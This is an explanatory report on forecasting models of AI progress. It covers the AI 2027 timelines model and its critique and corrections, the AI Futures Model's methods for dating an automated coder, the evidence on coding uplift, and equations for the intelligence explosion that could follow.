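The definitional argument shows at most that growth becomes superexponential eventually, not that this starts at 15 minutes, as the April model assumed. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. He later estimated how difficult various jumps in horizon would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. They implied a shrinkage of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. By his own account, then, the curve is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept it because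 he had found no equally simple curve that fitted his views better.

In his first reply to titotal, Lifland said that someone confident that growth was not superexponential should consider an SC by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, though he still put the chance above 10%.

### The fit to past data

To test the model, titotal ran it backwards and compared the results with METR's earlier measurements. With Jurkovic's median inputs, the superexponential curve missed them badly, while the exponential curve came closer.

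Part of the cause was an error in the modelled speed-up from AI assistance. When run backwards to 2022, the code produced a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI had made researchers slower. As titotal pointed out, this contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up software progress by 3 to 30%.

The authors traced the fault to the way the code filled in values between today's multiplier and the SC's. Lifland had meant to make the extra speed, the multiplier minus one, grow by a constant factor. The code instead applied the constant factor to the whole multiplier. With 1.1 today and 8.5 for an SC, the values halfway are:

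- intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The code therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder (SC). Correcting this error alone makes the time-horizon model's median date about nine months later.

With the correction, the superexponential curve fits the past much better, while the exponential curve fits the earliest measurements worse. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits that the good fit was partly luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publication. It also describes such tests as weak evidence, because METR's trend has few points and combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

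The same scarcity of data makes a good fit weak evidence for any one curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable values, and they matched about equally well. For 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also tried six curves, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. Their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from within a year to ten years away, and one curve never reached it. The AI 2027 team agreed with this part of the critique. They had relied mainly on conceptual arguments, so the data can't settle the disagreement.

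RE-Bench raised a similar problem. The S-shaped curve assumes a ceiling that the data don't determine, and when titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out close to the scores already achieved. Lifland answered that the ceiling couldn't be that low, because reference solutions score 1.0. He was right, but titotal had also noticed that the simulation doesn't use the curve at all. It uses dates that the forecasters chose by judgment. The authors clarified this in their write-up. They also accepted that the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts of the model fitted together poorly, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

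### The published graph

The *AI 2027* website displayed a graph of METR's measurements with a steeply rising curve through them. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later shared versions of the graph in which newly released OpenAI systems were close to the curve. Kokotajlo added that it was much too early to draw conclusions.

titotal discovered that the curve did not come from the model. Its caption described doublings that get 15% easier each time, whereas the model used 10%. Lifland had drawn it as a simplified illustration of the scenario and had run out of time to replace it with a real run. When he compared it with simulated runs that reach the SC in March 2027, it lay at the edge of them, with higher horizons during 2025 than a typical run.

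Months later the authors themselves found another error in it. The code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so the plotted curve had a different shape from the one the caption described. The intended curve is much closer to typical runs than the plotted one.

They apologised for the error but thought that titotal had overstated its importance. A typical run of the model has lower horizons in 2025 than the published curve. New systems that matched the curve were therefore ahead of the model's typical run, and a correct graph would have made them look like stronger evidence for early dates. This is a fair point about the direction of the error's effect. But they also accept that those results mainly showed how fast horizons were doubling at the time, and gave little evidence about whether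 the doublings would keep getting shorter.

### How far the corrections moved the forecast

The largest single correction came from Johnson, not from titotal or the authors. Johnson suggested or inspired all the changes in Lifland's May 2025 update, which the AI Futures Project put online in June. The table shows each change's effect on the median, in months.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
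|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen | +5 | −1 |
| A range for software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
| A higher starting share for software, 55% instead of 50% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast for the growth of the research workforce | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast for the growth of compute | 0 | +2 |
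| A range for the shrinkage of doubling times | +1 | +1 |
| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

The single effects don't add up exactly, because each comes from its own set of 5,000 random runs.

The April model turned a research speed-up directly into faster software progress. The updated model, like Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, assumes that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. Going from 100 units of effort to 200 then yields as much progress as going from 200 to 400, so AI assistance has to keep growing to maintain the pace.

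The second change addresses part of titotal's complaint about the curve. In the updated time-horizon model, only 25% of runs are superexponential from the start, and many others become superexponential later, once the AI reaches a longer horizon.

Lifland also found a mistake in his estimate for the cost-and-speed gap. He had reasoned about cost and speed when he should have reasoned about speed and the number of copies. The correct reasoning would have given 0.7 years from one of his data sources and 1.9 years from the other, compared with the 6.9 months (about 0.6 years) he had used.

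Together, the May changes and the interpolation fix move Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The median wait from publication almost doubles, from 28 months to 55. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 falls from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal's broader conclusion was that nobody should base life decisions on such a model, and that people should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that some forecast is unavoidable. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, is already betting on how long legal careers will last, with or without a number. This is a good reason to make forecasts, but it doesn't make any particular one reliable. In December 2025 the authors added a notice to the original page stating that its forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and in the same month they replaced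 the model.

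## How does the AI Futures Model date the full automation of coding?

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, has three stages. The first ends when a company has an automated coder (AC), the second when AI can take over AI research entirely, and the third when AI reaches superintelligence. All three stages use the same equations, but METR's time horizons matter only in the first, where they help set how capable an AC has to be.

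The AI Futures Project again starts by extending METR's trend to a required horizon. The rest of the first stage adjusts for factors that a purely exponential trend leaves out. Companies may run short of chips, money, staff or energy, which would slow the trend. AI help with research and superexponential growth would speed it up.

### How labour and compute become software progress

The model repeats these steps as it moves forward in time:

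1. Multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
2. Use an S-shaped curve to find the share of coding tasks that AI can do at that level.
3. Combine human coders and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour.
4. Combine coding labour with the compute available for experiments, which gives the rate at which the company can run experiments.
5. Multiply by research taste to get research effort.
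6. Turn research effort into better software, with diminishing returns.
7. Add the growth in training compute and return to step 1.

An extreme case shows how step 3 works. Suppose that AI does its share of the tasks instantly and the human coders spread out over the rest. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people and coding goes twice as fast. If AI can do 90%, coding goes ten times as fast. For an automated share f,

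uplift = 1 / (1 − f), so uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

If f follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, then f / (1 − f) grows exponentially, which makes uplift minus one a natural quantity to extrapolate.

The actual model is less extreme, because compute limits the labour of AI agents too. Its curve also rises towards a ceiling slightly above 100%. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. With the higher ceiling, uplift minus one grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as the AC approaches.

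Extra coders help less than faster coders do. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, having 100 times as many coders helps about as much as making the existing ones ten times faster. The compute in step 4 also limits the pace of research, but the modellers were very unsure by how much. Their 90% range for that pace with unlimited coding labour was 2 to 201 times normal.

One of the modellers conceded in an online discussion that the formula in step 3 is standard in economics but not necessarily good. He thought a model of how engineers delegate work to AI agents and review the results would be more accurate, but the team hadn't worked one out in time.

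### Which inputs rest on data?

| Input | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of past AI systems | METR's measurements |
| Time the horizon takes to double | METR's measurements, plus a judgment about which years to count |
| Growth of compute and research staff | Past figures, plus a forecast of when growth slows |
| Present coding uplift | Experiments and staff surveys that disagree widely |
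| Horizon that an AC needs | Judgment |
| How much each doubling of the horizon shortens the next | A theoretical argument and judgment |

The link between effective compute and coding ability is among the model's weakest parts. METR, which built a smaller, simplified version of the model, lists the relation between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of two key uncertainties behind timelines.

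METR plots measured horizons against release dates, but the model relates them to effective compute, so the code estimates how effective compute grew over the same period. Until August 2026, it made this estimate as if AI had not yet sped up research, an assumption the AI Futures Project came to regard as increasingly false. The assumption understates how much effective compute has gone into each recent gain in horizon. The remaining gains then appear to require less effective compute than they do, and the model dates the AC too early. The August version corrects this.

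### Why the date moved five years later

The AI Futures Project compared its old and new models by using Lifland's inputs and the older milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). With every input at its median and superexponential growth, the time-horizon model of April 2025 gives January 2027. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

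| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI assistance speeds up research less before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower forecast growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so a constant 2x boost to research would have kept software improving twice as fast forever. Johnson's critique had already led Lifland to fix this in May 2025. The old model also overestimated AI's contribution to research on the way to the SC. About half of that overestimate came from the interpolation error described earlier, and the other half from a deliberate but optimistic choice of how to fill in the values between the present and the SC.

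Nearly all of the delay came from changes in how the forecasters modelled progress and what they expected of its inputs. New measurements account for only about 0.6 years of it, because horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than Lifland's median assumption. Even that may overstate the slowdown, since the comparison leaves out the 50% horizon, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had done well.

If growth in the old model is exponential, its date is September 2028, and the difference shrinks to 3.25 years.

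### Setting the bar with a time horizon

The December model estimates how much effective compute an AC requires by extending the horizon trend to a required length. The forecasters disagree widely about that length. Kokotajlo's median for the 80% horizon was three years of human work. He cut it to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland had argued for about 130 years. Going from one year to 130 takes seven doublings, which would add 28 months at four months per doubling if growth were exponential. It is also unclear whether any finite horizon is the right requirement.

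The shape of the trend matters even more. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's inputs gave an AC in late 2029. Changing only the growth from superexponential to exponential delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months, which fits the data since 2024 better, gave 2030.

Kokotajlo doubted that changing only the curve makes sense. An exponential curve never reaches the unlimited horizon of an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. Anyone who prefers the exponential therefore has to define "horizon" differently, and might also need a different requirement for an AC.

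The recent speed-up could mean that the curve is bending upwards. Kokotajlo leaned against this reading in December, because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thought it more likely that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards the AI for succeeding at practice tasks. They can't keep scaling it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected a slowdown. The fast trend had continued by April, and he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland cut his to 4.5.

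An AI's horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 corresponds to about 17 months of progress. On tasks randomly chosen from AI companies' work, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

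A longer required horizon can make up for a constant gap between benchmark performance and real work, but if the gap widens, the benchmark trend overstates how fast AI is improving at real work. Redwood Research didn't see the gap for company tasks growing rapidly. Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implied. His evidence comes from actual work, which is what an AC has to do, but it covers only a few months.

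One advantage of the horizon method is that METR measures horizons directly. Kokotajlo worries that this will not last, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more. If METR has to stop measuring, forecasters may not be able to tell whether horizons are still growing exponentially or faster than that.

### Setting the bar with coding uplift

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if someone ran a good study of it every six months. Nobody has produced such a series, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made uplift their preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

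The method works by determining the S-shaped curve in step 2, which depends on today's uplift, the curve's shape, and the capability at which an AC arrives. The shape reflects whether AI masters most coding tasks long before the last few or masters nearly all of them at about the same time. The horizon method supplies the capability needed for an AC directly. In the uplift method, the forecaster enters how fast uplift is growing today, and the model calculates that capability from the curve.

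The full model's median uplift at AC is 32x. The uplift can be this high, even though an AC working alone only has to match human coders working alone, because a company that has both can give people the few tasks that AI does worst and leave everything else to AI. Together they get far more done than either could separately.

The forecasters disagree much less about the uplift at AC than about the required horizon, and errors in the uplift shift the forecast date less. Raising it from 10x to 40x adds about 2.1 doublings of uplift minus one, or about 11 months if each doubling takes five months. Uplift minus one also seems to grow more nearly exponentially than horizons do, so the date depends less on the choice of curve.

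The main weakness is that uplift is hard to measure. Halstead adds that its growth might slow. AI systems' technical skills may improve faster than their judgment or their reliability in doing what users want, and engineers would then have to keep checking the systems' work. He notes that such problems have already limited uplift, so the current trend should partly reflect them.

### Setting the bar with revenue

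The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project tried a very crude version, which calculated that revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1x annually, would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

The August version ties revenue to capability instead of to the date. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the leading systems gain about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relation and guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an AC. In the model, slower data centre construction slows the growth of capability and therefore of revenue.

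Revenue reflects customers' willingness to pay for AI, which is an indirect sign of coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research. The forecasters allow for this by assuming slower growth than in the past. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters' median for current growth is fivefold to sevenfold a year. They still have to guess what revenue corresponds to an AC, much as they had to guess the horizon.

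### Combining the three

Each forecaster runs the three methods separately and pools the results using his own weights. A method with half the weight supplies half of the simulated futures. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight. In August 2026, after further adjustments, the final median dates for an AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

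The three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied. But the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be. The same people chose all the inputs, and they admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. All three methods use the same equations and the same forecasts of compute and staff, so a mistake in any of these would affect all three dates.

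### The three-parameter model, worked through

The simple uplift model leaves out most of this machinery and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant interval. The time until an AC is

months = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x now, 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months. He used 20x instead of the full model's 32x because the full model ignores the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people. The extra speed therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

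| Date | Extra speed | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2x |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3x |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5x |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9x |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17x |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20x |

Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, they take 21 months, which gives May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Uplift now | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
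|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 20x | 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 10x | 5 months | 3.2 | December 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 5.0 | September 2028 |

An error in the estimate of today's uplift matters most when the true uplift is close to 1x, because going from an extra speed of 0.04 to 1 takes more doublings than going from 1 to 19.

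Kokotajlo's final median was six months earlier than the simple model's date. In the full model, the doublings get shorter as AC approaches, and AI also speeds up the growth of effective compute. Both effects make the date earlier, but the higher uplift at AC makes it later.

### From ranges to a distribution

The forecasters give each input a range, and a small example shows how this affects the date. Suppose today's uplift is 1.5x, 2x or 3x, the uplift at AC is 10x, 20x or 40x, and the doubling time is 3.5, 5 or 8 months. The middle values are Kokotajlo's medians, and each has a 50% chance. The outer values are chosen here for illustration, and each has a 25% chance. If the inputs are independent, all 27 combinations are possible, and the formula gives a date for each.

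| Year | Chance that the AC arrives | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 33% | 33% |
| 2028 | 47% | 80% |
| 2029 | 12% | 92% |
| 2030 | 8% | 100% |

The median is still May 2028. The 10th percentile is July 2027, ten months earlier, and the 90th is June 2029, 13 months later. The late side is longer because the formula multiplies its inputs, so a slow doubling time adds the most delay when many doublings remain.

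In this example, the AC always arrives by the end of 2030, whereas Lifland's 90th percentile in August 2026 was October 2070. The example assumes a constant doubling time, which rules out the slowest futures, in which compute growth slows or uplift stalls. It also leaves out Lifland's adjustments to the model's output.

### How good is the evidence for uplift?

METR has measured the effect of AI coding tools by comparing how long developers take on tasks with and without them. In its first study, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%, a result quoted in FeedBagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data*. The developers also overestimated how much AI was helping them.

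METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. The results suggested an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. In the announcement quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR explains that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on any one task is a poor measure of how much they get done. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

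Anthropic's staff surveys give much higher numbers. In September 2025, the median answer among heavy users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, the geometric mean was 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. The extra speed grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and after correcting for this, Lifland and colleagues got a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

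Kokotajlo argues that staff probably exaggerate, but that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration has grown. He is right if staff always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, because the factor then cancels out. Other errors do change the doubling time. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.1x instead of 1.25x, the uncorrected doubling time falls from two months to 1.4, and if it was 1.5x, it rises to 2.7. The two surveys also asked different groups and averaged the answers in different ways. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both sensed that the doubling time was longer.

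Small samples add to the problem. When Anthropic asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, their estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

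METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers, who said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and by 2x in March 2026. They expected 2.5x in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the gap between perceived and actual speed-ups. If value is a proxy for coding speed, the growth from 1.3x to 2x implies a doubling time of about seven months, which would move Kokotajlo's AC date from May 2028 to January 2029. The respondents' forecast for the following year implies a doubling time of more than 20 months and an AC date in late 2033. Value is not the same as speed, and most of the respondents don't work at the leading AI company, but the comparison shows that the AC date depends heavily on whose answers a forecaster uses.

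Two other approaches estimate the speedup without asking people how much faster they feel. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. It compares the time the staff spent on each task with a language model's estimate of how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The paper treats these figures as a soft upper bound and the true productivity gain as substantially lower. The figures cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent.

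In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and applies several standard economic models to this increase. All of them imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. If AI writes longer or worse code than people do, eight times as many lines represent much less than eight times as much work.

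This evidence is consistent with Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x in mid-2026, but it does little to rule out 1.5x or 3x. The doubling time is even less certain, because it depends on comparing two such estimates.

By November 2026, self-reported productivity gains had jumped again. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews. If it accurately measured coding uplift, less than one doubling would remain before 20x, and at five months per doubling an AC would arrive around March 2027. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Limited compute for experiments could explain part of the difference, and exaggeration the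 rest.

Lifland and colleagues also warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic. But they had underestimated AI's overall effect on research. They infer from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up at least that large by then.

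## How do models date the intelligence explosion that follows?

When a company has an automated coder, people may still choose its experiments and interpret the results. To date the intelligence explosion, modellers must estimate how long AI then takes to master the rest of AI research, and how fast progress is after that. The AI Futures Model simulates both steps in detail. Economists model the period after full automation with a much shorter equation, which shows more clearly what determines whether progress speeds up.

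### The feedback law

Chan and colleagues write the equation like this, leaving out a constant that sets the units:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. This is GATE's growth equation with β in place of φ: λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

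growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If effort stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises. A human research field can keep the growth rate steady only by recruiting more and more people.

Full automation changes this, because better software enlarges the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models process). On RE-Bench, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing one number by the other gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. If a software improvement then halves the compute behind each token, the same chips can run 40 million. Effort is therefore proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

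growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. When λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A, so progress accelerates. This is the same as saying that the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. At exactly 1 progress continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it fades.

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill made for three subfields of AI. These values give an r of 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Starting from there, the doublings run as follows:

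| Doubling of A | Length in months | Months since full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 |
| 8th | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 |
| All later doublings together | 1.7 | 19.0 |

After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues therefore estimate that about 17 months after full automation, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

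### Why the equation reaches infinity

In the last row of the table, as in the superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* model, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the continuous version of the equation, the current doubling time shrinks at a constant rate of 0.39 × ln 2, or 0.27 months, every month. If it starts at 4.5 months, it reaches zero after 4.5 / 0.27, or about 16.7 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives both this figure and the 19.0 months in the table. They differ because 4.5 months is the actual length of the first doubling in the table, but only the doubling time at the initial pace in the continuous version. Software progress speeds up from the first day in the continuous version, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months.

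Neither figure is a prediction. Software quality would be doubling about every 32 hours five days before the end of the 16.7 months, and about every 3.2 hours half a day before the end, even though training a large model currently takes months. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, hardware can run only so fast, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year.

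Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the infinity to the singularities in physicists' models, which mark the point where some effect missing from the model must take over. He adds that the equation could still describe most of the growth well. If software quality levels off only after a millionfold improvement, a curve that fits until shortly before then is still useful.

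People have taken such a date too literally before. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve from the same family to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite.

The 16.7 months also depend heavily on the starting pace. They are counted from full automation, but the 4.5-month doubling time describes research that people still largely direct. A sudden workforce of millions might start faster, and halving the first doubling time would halve every other time in the table. A slower figure comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, efficiency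 doubled about every nine months, which would stretch the 16.7 months to about 33. This measure is narrow, however, because it leaves out whatever algorithms have added to the abilities of larger models.

### How well do the data support an r above 1?

The next table shows what happens to the continuous equation when r changes and everything else stays the same.

| r | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Months until the equation reaches infinity |
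|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Never | Never |
| 1.1 | 58 | 64 |
| 1.2 | 29 | 32 |
| 1.39 | 15 | 16.7 |
| 1.9 | 6 | 7 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a feedback loop that fades.

Knowing r precisely wouldn't be enough to date the explosion, because r determines only whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. GATE's starting values (λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32) give an r of 1.25 and a difference of 0.08, so the equation takes 81 months to reach infinity. With the same r but a β of 1.01, the difference is about 0.25 and the equation takes 26 months.

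A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Ord explains that theorists normally assume a λ of at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Part of the excess might come from how Ho and Whitfill measured research effort, which was by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. If neighbouring fields also contributed and grew faster than the subfield, then total effort grew faster than the count, and the estimates of both λ and r are too high.

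Chan and colleagues list further reasons why the true r could differ. The estimates come from years in which companies also expanded their compute quickly. Some of the gains that researchers credit to software may have needed that expansion, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. But most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run, such as those from giving a model better tools, and counting them could raise r. Gains in ability could also raise r. A company with a huge number of mediocre researchers may still lack the one brilliant researcher it needs, so using an improvement to make an AI smarter may help research more than using it to run extra copies.

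The argument that effort is proportional to A works best for the compute needed to run a model, but existing estimates of r are for the compute needed to train one. On this evidence, r is more likely than not to be above 1, but nobody has measured it under the conditions that matter for an intelligence explosion.

### When improvements arrive at random

The feedback law describes smooth progress and gives a single date. Li and colleagues replace it with a process in which improvements arrive one at a time:

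1. Wait a random time for the next improvement. The average wait is proportional to 1/A^(λ−β), so it gets shorter as software gets better.
2. Multiply A by a fixed factor.
3. Return to step 1 with a shorter average wait.

In this process, the explosion happens if and only if r is above 1, so chance affects only its date. With Chan and colleagues' values and improvements that each double A, the average waits are 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 months and so on, as in the first table, and the average time to infinity is 19.0 months. But 5% of runs reach infinity within 9.7 months, and another 5% take longer than 31.9 months.

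The spread depends on how lumpy progress is. These figures follow from the formulas that Li and colleagues derive, with the same starting pace in each row:

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average wait for the first one | Average time to infinity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10 days | 16.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 10 | 15 months | 25 months | 16 months |

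Unusually short and long waits cancel out when progress consists of many small steps, but with only a few big steps, the date depends mostly on how long the first one takes.

The forecast's uncertainty shrinks as the explosion approaches, but only in proportion to the time left. After each improvement, the rest of the process is an exact copy of the whole, with every average wait shortened by the same factor. If each improvement doubles A and the next is due in one month on average, then an average of 4.2 months remain until the explosion, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 months. If the next is due in one week on average, the same numbers apply in weeks.

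Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a measure in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. Li and colleagues calculate that it has to start while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues assume a doubling time of 4.5 months at the start of the process, so a government that waited until then would be too late to have a 95% chance.

Watching for the acceleration may not help much either. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and must decide whether progress is steady or accelerating. Their lower bound implies that this observer needs at least six doublings to keep the chance of error at 5%, and that only about a fifth of the expected time is left after six. The observer can decide earlier if the improvements are small. Real observers see only model releases, papers and companies' own reports.

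All of this assumes that λ and β are known. If r might lie just above 1, the waiting time becomes far more uncertain. The continuous equation reaches infinity after

1 / [(λ − β) × g]

where g is the starting growth rate, 0.154 per month. When λ − β is 0.39, the wait is 16.7 months. At 0.01 it is 54 years, and at 0.001 it is 540. Values this close to zero are unlikely, but the waits they produce grow as fast as their probability shrinks, and the average wait turns out to be infinite. It is infinite even if the forecaster considers only futures in which the explosion certainly happens.

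Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 and gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In futures where r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% of them take more than five years and 7.4% more than ten. For long waits, the chance of exceeding a given length halves when that length doubles. Waits of ten to twenty years therefore add as much to the average as waits of twenty to forty years, and the same holds for every further doubling, so the average is infinite. Including the 26% of futures with no explosion raises the median to about 27 months.

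Li and colleagues say these numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development. The numbers are still a reason to distrust any "expected date" for the explosion and to ask for percentiles instead.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model starts its takeoff from an automated coder (AC) rather than from full automation, so it also has to include how AI acquires research taste. In its second stage, the time from AC to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

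The third stage runs from SAR to superintelligence. The model tracks a further milestone on the way, a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. What matters most here is whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project tests this by asking what would happen if only taste improved, with no further growth in compute and no better coding. It calls the case in which the doublings still get shorter a taste-only singularity. Three inputs decide whether it occurs:

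- how much more a top researcher learns from each chosen experiment than a median one
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly ideas get harder to find

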